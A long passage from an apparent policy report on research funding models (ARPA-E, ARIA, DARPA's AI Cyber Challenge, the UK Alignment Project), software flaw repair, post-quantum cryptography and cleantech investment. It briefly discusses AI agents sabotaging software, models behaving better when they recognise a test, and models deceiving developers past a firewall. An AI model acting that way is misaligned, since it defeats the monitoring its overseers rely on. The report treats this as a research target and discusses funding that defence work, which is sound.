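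In December 2009, for example, ARPA-E's BEEST programme asked for electric car batteries that would cost less than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when packs cost well over $1,000. A few months later it gave ten teams about $35 million in total. One team, Pellion, set out to make batteries from magnesium, later switched to lithium and closed in 2019. Another, from MIT and the battery maker A123, planned to pump a thick energy-storing liquid through the battery. The company 24M took over that work and put similar material into ordinary cells without pumping it. In 2020 the Japanese manufacturer Kyocera began selling a home battery that used these cells.

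One of the ideas reached customers after ten years, though not in the market ARPA-E intended. That is a fairly respectable result for high-risk research, but anyone counting on BEEST to deliver cheap car batteries by a certain date would have been disappointed. Car battery prices fell far below $250 per kilowatt-hour anyway, mostly because manufacturers kept improving ordinary lithium-ion batteries.

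ARPA-E's budget fell from $460 million in fiscal 2025 to about $350 million in 2026, and a House bill would cut it to $300 million in 2027 (Hill Heat, *Markup of FY26 Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Bill*, 2025, and *Appropriations Update*). President Trump has repeatedly tried to abolish the agency or deprive it of funding. The Energy Department also lost innovation staff when the administration offered employees deferred resignation (Allsup, *What’s left of the federal government’s energy innovation staff*, 2026). Still, in December ARPA-E launched FASTER, a trial of quicker funding decisions for exploratory research outside its established programmes (Patel, *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies*, 2026).

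### Did ARPA-E's money make a difference?

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed ARPA-E in 2017 using its internal data, interviews and case studies. About a quarter of the funded teams had attracted further money, half had published in scientific journals and 13% had obtained patents. The reviewers saw no sign that the agency was failing, but thought six years was too short to expect any visible effect on the energy system.

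By the time of a second review in August 2026, ARPA-E had given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects, or about $2.5 million each. At least 173 companies had come out of these projects and raised $15.2 billion from private investors, as Hiar (2026) reports in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. That is about $3.60 of private money for every public dollar, but some of these companies would surely have raised money without ARPA-E.

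*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 startups that won ARPA-E money in 2010 with 1,262 other clean-energy startups of the same age. The others included applicants that ARPA-E had rejected, companies with grants from another Energy Department office, and companies in neither group. The measures of business success were being acquired, going public, surviving until 2019, and raising venture capital, according to Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone*.

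| ARPA-E startups compared with | Patents | Business success |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants | More | Better |
| Other clean-energy startups | About twice as many | No significant difference |

Startups with other government grants didn't have the advantage in patents that ARPA-E's startups had, according to UMass Amherst. This is some evidence that ARPA-E's way of working helps, and not just public money. But ARPA-E chose which startups to fund, so they may have been more inventive from the start. The comparison with rejected applicants has the same problem. If ARPA-E is merely good at spotting strong companies, its money adds less than the table suggests.

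The disappointing result on business success is also uncertain, because 25 companies is a small sample. If 30% of ordinary startups succeed and ARPA-E made no difference, the success rate among 25 startups could still easily range from about 12% to 48%, so the study could have missed a substantial benefit. In comments reported by eeNews Europe's *Call for UK cleantech version of ARPA*, Goldstein suggests that ARPA-E helped companies with riskier technology do as well as safer ones. She also thinks they needed more public support after the grant, when they had a working invention but few customers.

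### Which fields suit the model

Technologies often follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach their limits. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) argues that the ARPA model suits research that has a practical mission, concerns a technology near the start of its S-curve, and belongs to a field where good ideas often fail to find money or users. The model makes little sense for a mature technology that companies are already improving. Goldstein told the University of Cambridge that there was also no evidence it would work well as a general science fund.

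A practical mission needs targets that a director can check, and some AI safety work has them. For example, a programme could ask for a monitor that catches 99% of an agent's attempts to sabotage software while adding less than 1% to computing costs. The results would be harder to trust than BEEST's because a model, unlike a battery, may behave better when it recognizes a test. The director would have to pay a second team to keep inventing new kinds of sabotage to test the monitor. Nobody yet knows what numerical target to set for aligning systems much more capable than today's.

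AI safety has plenty of early-stage ideas, including interpretability and Bengio's Scientist AI, and companies have reasons to neglect some of them. A developer in a race may prefer a small improvement to next month's model over a new design that takes five years. But frontier developers have a lot of money and hire many of the best researchers, so an idea that looks neglected today may be a standard feature in a year. The agency's director has to guess which ideas companies will pursue anyway, which is much harder in AI than in batteries because AI companies move so fast.

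Finding a customer is the hardest condition to meet, and DARPA has an advantage because the military can buy what it funds. Its HACMS programme, which started in 2012, paid for software with mathematical proofs that certain kinds of attack were impossible. DARPA then hired hackers to try to break into a drone and a helicopter running this software. In one test the hackers already controlled part of the helicopter's computer but couldn't reach the flight controls. HACMS had a clear target, a neglected method and a customer, but proving things about large programs took too much expert work.

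DARPA's research on the robustness of AI itself has been less conclusive. In 2019 it launched GARD, a programme to protect AI from deceptive inputs, such as stickers that make an image classifier misread a road sign. The researchers built free tools for testing defences, and in 2024 DARPA began passing them to the Pentagon's AI office. The tools are useful, but the programme didn't produce a general defence. A newer DARPA programme, SABER, tests how well military AI stands up to attack. DARPA had promised more than $2 billion for AI research over five years in 2018, but most of that was for making AI more capable or useful. (Its AI Cyber Challenge, a prize competition, paid for defensive software instead.)

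The obvious customers for alignment research are the frontier developers. A successful method could spread easily, since persuading four or five companies would cover most of the frontier. But a method that costs too much or delays a release may have no customers unless a law creates them. Defensive technology has better customers, such as the owners of power grids and hospitals, because they suffer the damage themselves.

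### ARIA changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the closest British copy of the ARPA model. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI act only with a mathematical proof that the risk was acceptably low. For instance, an AI that balances a power grid would have to prove that its plan kept the chance of a blackout below a set level. The proof would depend on a mathematical model of the grid, so the programme funded tools for writing such models. It also planned to fund AI that could use the tools, and trials in industry.

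ARIA had reserved £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for a non-profit organization to develop the specialized AI. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why nobody received the money. Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected, so he thought ordinary commercial models would probably soon do the job. When he told colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants, ARIA's technology chief replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call soon afterwards.

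Few research agencies would have cancelled a call so close to the deadline. Cancelling it let ARIA spend the £18 million on better tools instead of on something frontier developers were about to provide. The episode is good evidence of the ARPA model's flexibility, but it also shows how quickly a funding plan for AI can go out of date. Less than two years after ARIA published the plan, a third of the budget was set aside for the wrong work, whereas the BEEST teams would have needed far longer than that just to get a battery into production.

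ARIA also gave up its larger ambition of building agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, which would have required limiting all other uses. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, says timely international agreement has become less likely. According to ARIA's programme page, rapid progress has also disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available. The programme therefore cancelled its second call for industrial applications and moved its main effort to cybersecurity.

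ARIA switched from safety technology to defensive technology because the safety technology would have worked only with a limit that looked unlikely. A verified firewall doesn't need that limit, but it offers little protection against a model that tries to deceive its own developer.

The new work builds on HACMS, whose former manager, Kathleen Fisher, now runs ARIA. Ammann expects AI to do most of the laborious proof-writing that held the method back. Funded teams work in eight-week cycles to build security software and prove its main properties, and another team then tries to break in. At the end of 2026, ARIA had not yet announced the winners of its first cybersecurity call. An earlier team had interviewed more than 80 people in the drug industry and modelled the industry's supply chains. The programme hasn't yet shown that its tools make an important real system safer.

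It may also make frontier AI more capable. Dalrymple wants developers to train their models on the free tools, because a proof checker gives feedback and is hard for a model to cheat. He calls this a win-win, since better models would make the tools more useful. He could well be right about cybersecurity, but this training would probably also make models better at mathematics and programming in general, and a funder would have to count that as a capability externality.

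### Sixty bets on alignment

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, funds alignment more directly. According to its page on *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers also get computing power and advice from the institute's staff. The institute's *Our priority research areas* includes how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, and how to build systems that don't try in the first place.

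The average grant is about £450,000, enough to fund a few researchers for a couple of years. The project funds many independent ideas in eight countries and doesn't give one director a target to hit. This is closer to ordinary science funding than to ARPA-E, and it seems sensible for a problem nobody knows how to solve yet. ARPA-style management would fit better once one of the ideas works well enough to set a target for it.

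The institute awarded the first grants in February 2026, so it is too early to expect results. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the government promised a second round for that summer. The project's page now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A gap like this is a problem for universities, which have to decide years ahead whether to train students in a subject.

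| Programme | Money | Who would use the results | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E | About $350 million in 2026 | Energy companies and their customers | At least 173 companies since 2009 |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million over about three and a half years | Owners of critical software and infrastructure | Tools in development |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million in one round | Mostly frontier developers | Grants awarded in 2026 |

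### Small budgets and borrowed models

The two British AI programmes together have about £86 million (roughly $115 million). Anthropic raised about 700 times as much by selling shares in November 2026. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn reasonably asks whether safety funding can keep up with an industry growing this fast.

But ARPA-E's budget is tiny compared with its industry's spending too. The world invests more than $3 trillion a year in energy, about 10,000 times ARPA-E's budget. If frontier developers spend $300 billion a year, the British programmes are larger in proportion to their industry, even with their money spread over several years. Most spending in both industries goes on building and running things, so a research budget doesn't have to match it. The bigger difference is that ARPA-E was meant to work alongside other policies. Other public programmes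 paid for far more energy research, and guaranteed prices and tax credits created a market for the results. AI safety has very little market support of this kind.

Governments could do more to support AI safety as buyers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest that the AI Security Institute help set standards for testing AI in critical infrastructure, so that public bodies can hire certified British firms. They don't want the institute to become a research funder, because its technical staff are scarce. Britain has also started to spend much more on security. An October 2026 plan gives £415 million to four programmes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

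The same plan includes a biosecurity laboratory to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in resources, more than twice the combined budget of Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project. OpenAI also provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business support it too. Solar researchers never had to rely on coal companies in this way. There is no sign that the AI companies have steered the grants, but a researcher who hopes for more of their money has a reason to avoid conclusions that would cost them a lot, such as that a certain kind of model is too dangerous to release.

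Access to the models is harder to replace than money. The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company share a model before release. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic hadn't submitted a model, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*. The institute regained access after 17 days, when the White House reversed its request, and a bigger budget wouldn't have restored access sooner.

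Many alignment researchers could work without the developers' help. They can inspect and retrain the best open-weight models, which are close behind the frontier. Developers of closed models rarely allow this. A government could buy computing power for this work and let researchers use it without any company's permission. To test the newest closed models before release, the institute would still need either the developers' continued goodwill or a law requiring access, and such a law would itself limit the release of models.

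## What publicly funded AI defence has achieved

Researchers can test software defences on ordinary programs, without access to an unreleased AI model. DARPA did this on a large scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a similar American agency for health research. The challenge is probably the best-documented public attempt to build a defence with AI. Unlike a typical ARPA-style programme, it paid mainly for results, through prizes.

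### A contest in repairing software

Each team in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had to build a system that finds and repairs security flaws in software without human help. Of the 42 teams that entered, seven reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours. Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won $4 million. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori won $3 million and $1.5 million. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for using their models.

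The systems worked on copies of real open-source software, such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organizers planted most of the flaws so that a model couldn't just reproduce the answer from its training data. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to one. In the final, each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

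Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a detailed study of the final, explain that the points reflected how much of a software developer's time a submission would save or waste:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves a flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that fixes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on another tool's warning | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report linking the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

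For the first three kinds, a last-minute submission earned half the points of an immediate one. Mistakes also lowered the score, so a system that was right 40% of the time on a task lost 13% of its score for that task.

### From a crash to a patch

Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes of memory for a user's name but doesn't check the name's length before copying it in. A 200-character name would overwrite the neighbouring memory, which might let an attacker take over the program.

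Most of the systems combined fuzzing with a language model to find such a flaw. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs to see which ones crash it. It is fast, but random changes rarely produce a valid PDF file, for example, so it may never reach the code that handles PDFs. A language model can read that code, work out what input it expects and write a script to generate it. The model can also look for suspicious lines and try to write an input that triggers the flaw directly.

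The system then tests for the flaw by running the program with the 200-character name. If the program crashes, anyone can confirm the flaw by repeating the test, without relying on the model's output.

To patch the flaw, a language model reads the crash report and the surrounding code, works out the cause and writes a fix, such as a check on the length of the name. The system rebuilds the program, tries the long name again and runs the project's usual tests. If any step fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. Some systems also tried other crashing inputs, or fuzzed the patched program for a few minutes to see whether the flaw was gone.

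### 54 flaws found and 43 patched

Between them, the seven systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11. A patch took 45 minutes on average, compared with two hours in the 2024 semifinal.

The results are reported with two sets of percentages. Andrew Carney, who managed the challenge, announced them as shares of 70 planted flaws (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*), but DARPA later corrected the total to 63.

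| | Semifinal, out of 59 | Final as announced, out of 70 | Final as corrected, out of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |

The teams patched 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the planted flaws they found. In one passage DARPA mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws and 12 patches for them, while DARPA counts 18 and 11, and they don't explain the difference.

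The best-known figure from the final is a cost of about $152 per task. Carney gives this as the cost per success, where a success can be a proof, a patch, a verdict or a linked report, so it isn't the cost of repairing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in the final, enough for about 2,400 successes at $152 each. Even seven perfect systems couldn't have produced that many from 63 flaws, so the figure presumably counts repeats. (One system sent in more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.)

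Dividing the $359,000 by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 per flaw. Anyone running a single system would spend less, since seven systems were all working on the same flaws, but $8,300 is a safer figure to budget with than $152. It is still cheap, since companies sometimes pay outside researchers hundreds of thousands of dollars for a serious flaw.

### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta scored 393 points and Trail of Bits, in second place, scored 219. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to reliability. The Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed the systems of Trail of Bits and Theori, which scored little in the later rounds. Another team lost most of its patch points to a bug in its own submission software.

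The study's researchers conclude that a system that only applied simple tools reliably would have finished in the top three. Many of them were on Team Atlanta, but their experiments support the conclusion. They tried simple tools on each of the 63 planted flaws under ideal conditions. Ordinary fuzzing found 34, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, correctly patched 33 when given an input that triggered the flaw.

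The language models did add something. Six of the systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that ordinary fuzzing had missed, mostly in tasks where the system only had to examine a recent change. But much of what DARPA paid for was the engineering needed to make known methods work together for six days without a person stepping in. Governments may find such engineering easier to buy than a scientific breakthrough.

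The patches were less reliable than the proofs. In the experiments, 38% of the Claude Code patches that passed every automatic test were wrong. A common mistake was to stop an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. Even the more accurate teams in the final got roughly one patch in five or six wrong. Newer models presumably do better, but someone who knows the software still has to read the patch.

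### Who uses the systems now

All seven finalists had to publish their systems as open-source software. DARPA and ARPA-H also set aside $1.4 million for teams that used them on important real-world programs. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. They earned $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. Many products contain these packages, so one repair can protect users of many products.

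Operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure have been much slower to adopt the systems. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators thought their own security staff were good enough, while others were interested but couldn't get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success working with the US health department on medical devices.

The systems also suit a contest better than a small software project. They ran on clusters of cloud computers and cost hundreds of dollars per task, whereas a volunteer needs something cheap that runs on one machine. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests include a category with tight limits on resources.

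### More flaws than anyone can fix

The security company VulnCheck counted 93,450 newly published software flaws in 2026 by early November, nearly twice the total of about 48,000 for all of 2025. Better AI tools for finding flaws are probably one reason. If attackers exploit a steady share of published flaws, defenders will face almost twice as many exploited flaws as in 2025.

Project Glasswing, the programme that gave Anthropic's partners Claude Mythos Preview, shows where the work piles up. It began with about 50 partners, according to Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. These are its figures for 2 November, as compiled in KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026):

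| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Patched by them | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) harshly criticises this record. In two months Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger and only 15 fixes. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) notes that only 217 flaws are counted as fixed, despite thousands of reports. VulnCheck has an interest in the subject because it sells data about software flaws. KIberblick objects that the 217 leaves out hundreds of patches that maintainers have released, and the ledger also omits whatever Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. But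 even by the more generous count, maintainers had patched only one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

Human checking is one bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had enough people to review only about 6,000. Its new service sends unchecked findings to projects that ask for them, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 reports that VulnCheck could examine, confirmed six as minor and hadn't yet assessed the other nine.

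Repair goes much faster when the people who find the flaws also control the software. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Careful checking before a report seems to help too. KIberblick's publisher runs a small AI search that confirms every flaw before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The company is describing its own product, and 120 findings is a manageable number, but the result suggests that a small number of reliable reports can do more good than a large number of doubtful ones.

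Even a finished patch protects nobody until people install it. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a widely used tool for building websites, released a fix for a critical flaw. The American credit bureau Equifax failed to install it on one of its websites. Attackers began stealing data through the flaw in May, and had taken personal data on about 147 million people by the time Equifax discovered them on 29 July. A better tool for finding flaws wouldn't have helped Equifax, because the patch had been available for about two months when the theft began.

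If finding a flaw takes 10 days, fixing it takes 30 and getting most users to install the fix takes 60, instant discovery would shorten the total from 100 days to 90, while halving the installation time would shorten it to 70. A government with money for defence should therefore probably spend less on better search tools and more on maintainers, people who check reports, and staff who can update a hospital's computers. Todd's October article, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, likewise reports that security experts consider repair the real bottleneck.

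### Giving defenders a head start

An input that proves a flaw exists is also the first step towards an attack. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the new tools could give attackers an advantage too. DARPA chose to publish the systems, which made them available to everyone, including criminals. Publishing them still seems reasonable, because the systems write patches as well as find flaws, and attackers could already use the commercial models inside them.

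Anthropic restricted access to its more capable model, and by October it offered three levels of access to different groups of defenders. A head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, others may soon be able to find many of the remaining flaws with open-weight models, which nobody can restrict.

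Attackers don't seem to have made much use of these flaws yet. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. But that count covers published flaws, many of which already have a patch, so it is weak evidence about the thousands that are still unpatched.

Researchers who find a software flaw usually keep it secret for a fixed period so that maintainers can repair it, and then publish it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 this period will fall from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. As models improve, the company sees different people finding the same flaw more often, so it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for three months. It will allow more time for infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and will send a patch with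 its reports where possible. The shorter deadline makes sense given how fast others can find the flaws, but it leaves overworked maintainers with as little as a third of the time to fix them.

### Defences built with frontier AI

In the final, the teams spent $82,000 of their $359,000 on language models, and about 94% of that $82,000 went to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Without those models, the systems would have been much closer to ordinary fuzzing. Anthropic reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. So defenders have gained mainly from a better general-purpose tool, rather than from moving down an experience curve by making more of the same product. Companies built that tool for other reasons, and attackers can use it too.

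AI could make mathematical proofs about software cheaper in the same way. An engineer can try to prove that no input will crash a program, instead of searching for inputs that do. The proof is written in a formal language, and a small, trusted program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. People still have to check that it proves the right thing.

Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years, but ARIA hopes AI will do most of this kind of work in future. An AI might prove, for instance, that the program in the earlier example, once repaired, can't crash with a memory error on any name of up to 10,000 characters.

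That guarantee wouldn't cover longer names, and a program with no memory errors can still send a password to the wrong person. But proofs avoid some of the work that burdens curl's maintainers, because a computer can reject a bad proof before anyone has to read it.

DARPA's HACMS programme helped to show what proofs could do, but making them practical for ordinary software may depend on frontier AI. Strict limits on training frontier models might therefore delay a useful defence. Limits on releasing a model wouldn't necessarily do so, since a developer can let selected defenders use a model it withholds from everyone else.

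### Encryption that was ready early

Sandberg's clearest example of a defence worth accelerating was encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Much of today's encryption depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233, but recovering the two numbers from 3,233 takes longer. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover two numbers that are each hundreds of digits long in a useful time, but a large quantum computer could.

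Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break today's public-key cryptography, but the American standards agency NIST asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016. Researchers spent years trying to break one another's proposals, and NIST published the first standards in 2024. The main ones rely on a different kind of mathematical problem from those used today, involving grids of points called lattices.

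The new standards were designed to resist quantum computers, but they also turned out to be useful when AI found weaknesses in older encryption, a threat that few people had planned for. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's new standards, which rest on different mathematics.

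Installing quantum-resistant encryption has been slow, as with software patches. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for American federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. New equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant encryption from 1 January 2027, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

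A late switch also exposes old messages, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic to read later. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports this warning from the National Security Agency (NSA), which also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for ten years, starts a four-year switch today, and somebody learns to break the old encryption six years from now. A record sent just before the switch is complete would stay secret for only two years.

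The new standards may not last forever either. In November, Anthropic shared a method for attacking the kind of lattice problem behind two of them. Ryan (2026) stresses in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the method doesn't break lattice-based encryption. It needs a large quantum computer and, against the actual standards, far more computation than older attacks. But strengthening the standards may add less security than cryptographers had thought, and somebody may improve the attack.

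The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) recommends continuing the switch away from the old encryption, since that is easier to break with a quantum computer. It also recommends combining methods based on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can replace one method quickly. Governments should treat their spending on the first standards as the start of a continuing cost.

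Research funding produced this defence years before most people needed it, but deadlines and purchasing rules are now a major reason organizations install it. These rules restrict what government agencies may use, but don't limit the AI models that find the weaknesses. Some organizations will need money as well as a deadline. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that the switch will be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organizations that may lack the funds or staff to move fast enough.

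## What the cleantech investment bust and Solyndra imply for safety startups

Private investors will also pay for defensive technology if they expect customers to buy it. A venture capital fund uses outside investors' money to buy shares in young companies and hopes to sell those shares within about ten years. Most of the companies fail, so one or two big successes have to make up for the rest.

Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies and nine of them lose everything. To double its investors' money over ten years, a return of about 7% a year, the fund has to sell its shares in the tenth for $200 million. If those shares are 12% of the company, the company has to be worth about $1.7 billion. A company worth $100 million would return only $12 million, however useful its product was to society.

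In 2006 venture funds began investing heavily in clean energy, as oil and gas grew more expensive and governments offered subsidies. Annual investment rose from $1.75 billion in 2006 to more than $5 billion in 2008, then fell to about $2 billion by 2013. Investors put in over $25 billion between 2006 and 2011 and got less than half of it back, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues, 2017).

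### Which companies lost the money

An earlier version of that article, by Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan (2016), gives the returns to investors who joined in a company's first major funding round:

| Type of clean-energy company | Returned per dollar invested |
|---|---|
| Software, including Nest's "smart" thermostats | About $3.50 |
| Finance for projects such as solar farms | $0.25 |
| Other, such as recycling and energy consulting | $0.20 |
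| New materials, chemicals or processes | $0.17 |
| New combinations of existing hardware | $0.05 |

More than 90% of the clean-energy companies funded after 2007 failed to return the original investment, a worse record than that of software or medical startups. The ten best companies in each field returned 11.6 times the investment in software, 8.6 times in clean energy and 4.2 times in medicine. So clean energy had some good investments, but very few. The clean-energy companies funded in 2010 returned 45% a year on average, but without Nest, which Google bought for $3.2 billion, they lost 23% a year.

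These are rough estimates. Many deals were private, so Gaddy and colleagues assumed that the early investors owned 12% of each company, and they counted most companies that had raised no money for three years as failures. The sample for 2006 had just ten clean-energy companies.

They blame the losses mainly on a poor fit with venture capital. New materials take a long time to perfect, and a company may need hundreds of millions of dollars for a factory before anyone knows whether its product works. It then has to compete on price with ordinary solar panels or oil. Drugs are also slow and expensive to develop, but large drug companies often buy a startup before its product is finished. Big energy companies rarely did this. But only 6% of the medical startups found a buyer on good terms, compared with just under 4% in clean energy, so such purchases can't explain much of the difference.

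### Were there enough customers?

Van den Heuvel and Popp (2022), in *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, doubt that cost and slowness were the main problem. They used data on almost 150,000 American startups founded between 2000 and 2020. Digital energy companies, which make products such as software for managing batteries, raised about half as much money as other clean-energy companies before being sold or listed on the stock market. If cost had been the problem, digital energy companies should have kept doing well. They did well at first, but those that got their first major investment after 2014 did as badly as the rest of clean energy.

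If good clean-energy companies had been short of money, the few that got some should also have stood out. Among software and internet companies founded from 2010 to 2016, those with venture funding were 36 percentage points more likely to reach a sale or listing than those without it. The gap was about the same in biotechnology. It was 12 points in digital energy and 3 points in other clean energy, and either of those could be chance. (It is also possible that even the funded energy companies got too little money.)

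Van den Heuvel and Popp think the bigger problem was weak demand, because customers didn't have to pay for the damage done by fossil fuels. They tested this using the Republican Scott Brown's unexpected Senate win in January 2010, which made the Waxman-Markey emissions cap very hard to pass. Clean-energy companies made up 4.9% of the startups that got their first major investment in the nine months before the election, and 3.7% in the nine months after. Clean-energy startups funded in the six months before the election were also less likely to raise more money later, as one would expect if investors had been counting on the cap and became choosier without it.

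But the test covers only 34 clean-energy startups, and the second result could be due to chance when the period is nine months instead of six. The comparison with software companies accounts for changes in the whole economy, but not for trouble specific to the energy business, such as falling solar panel prices.

They also found that clean energy had fewer very large successes. The best clean-energy investment in their data, the software company Opower, returned 56 times the money invested, while 36 digital companies returned more than 100 times. A solar company sells the same electricity as everyone else, so it can't charge much more for it, and a carbon price wouldn't change that.

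### How Solyndra failed in a growing market

Weak demand can't explain every failure. The world installed 6.2 gigawatts of solar power in 2008 and 16.6 gigawatts in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Market Dynamics That May Have Contributed to Solyndra's Bankruptcy* (2011). Solyndra, the most famous clean-energy startup to fail, went bankrupt in 2011.

Solyndra, founded in California in 2005, made glass tubes coated with a silicon-free material for the flat roofs of commercial buildings. This looked like a clever idea while silicon was scarce. In early 2008 silicon cost as much as $460 per kilogram, which added nearly $3 per watt to the cost of an ordinary solar panel.

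But silicon producers were already expanding. By September 2009, when the Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan for Solyndra's new factory, silicon cost less than $70 per kilogram. The loan came from a government bank, so taxpayers carried all the risk. Private investors put in about $1 billion more. Solyndra was selling its panels for $3.24 per watt around this time, but by one analysis they cost more than $6 per watt to make. Solar Industry's *A Cautionary Solar Story?* reports that the company had lost a total of $557.7 million by the end of 2009, and that its sales that year were less than half what it had forecast when it first applied for the guarantee.

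Solyndra hoped a bigger factory would lower its costs enough to sell panels for $2.00 to $2.35 per watt, but by August 2011 ordinary panels cost less than $1.20. The fall in panel prices that made Germany's subsidies so useful to the rest of the world ruined Solyndra. European governments were also cutting the subsidies that its customers relied on. In September 2011 the company laid off 1,100 people and filed for bankruptcy, having drawn $527 million of the loan.

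*The Department of Energy's Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015), the report of a four-year investigation by the department's Office of Inspector General, concluded that Solyndra had given the department inaccurate and misleading information. It called the conduct of some company officials "at best, reckless and irresponsible". Solyndra had claimed $2.2 billion in orders, overstating them by at least $700 million, according to PV Tech's *Solyndra used misleading information to get US$500 million loan* (2015). The inspector general also criticized the department for missing signs that the figures were unreliable. The deception helps explain why Solyndra got the loan, but an honest company with the same costs would have gone bankrupt too.

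### One bad loan in a large portfolio

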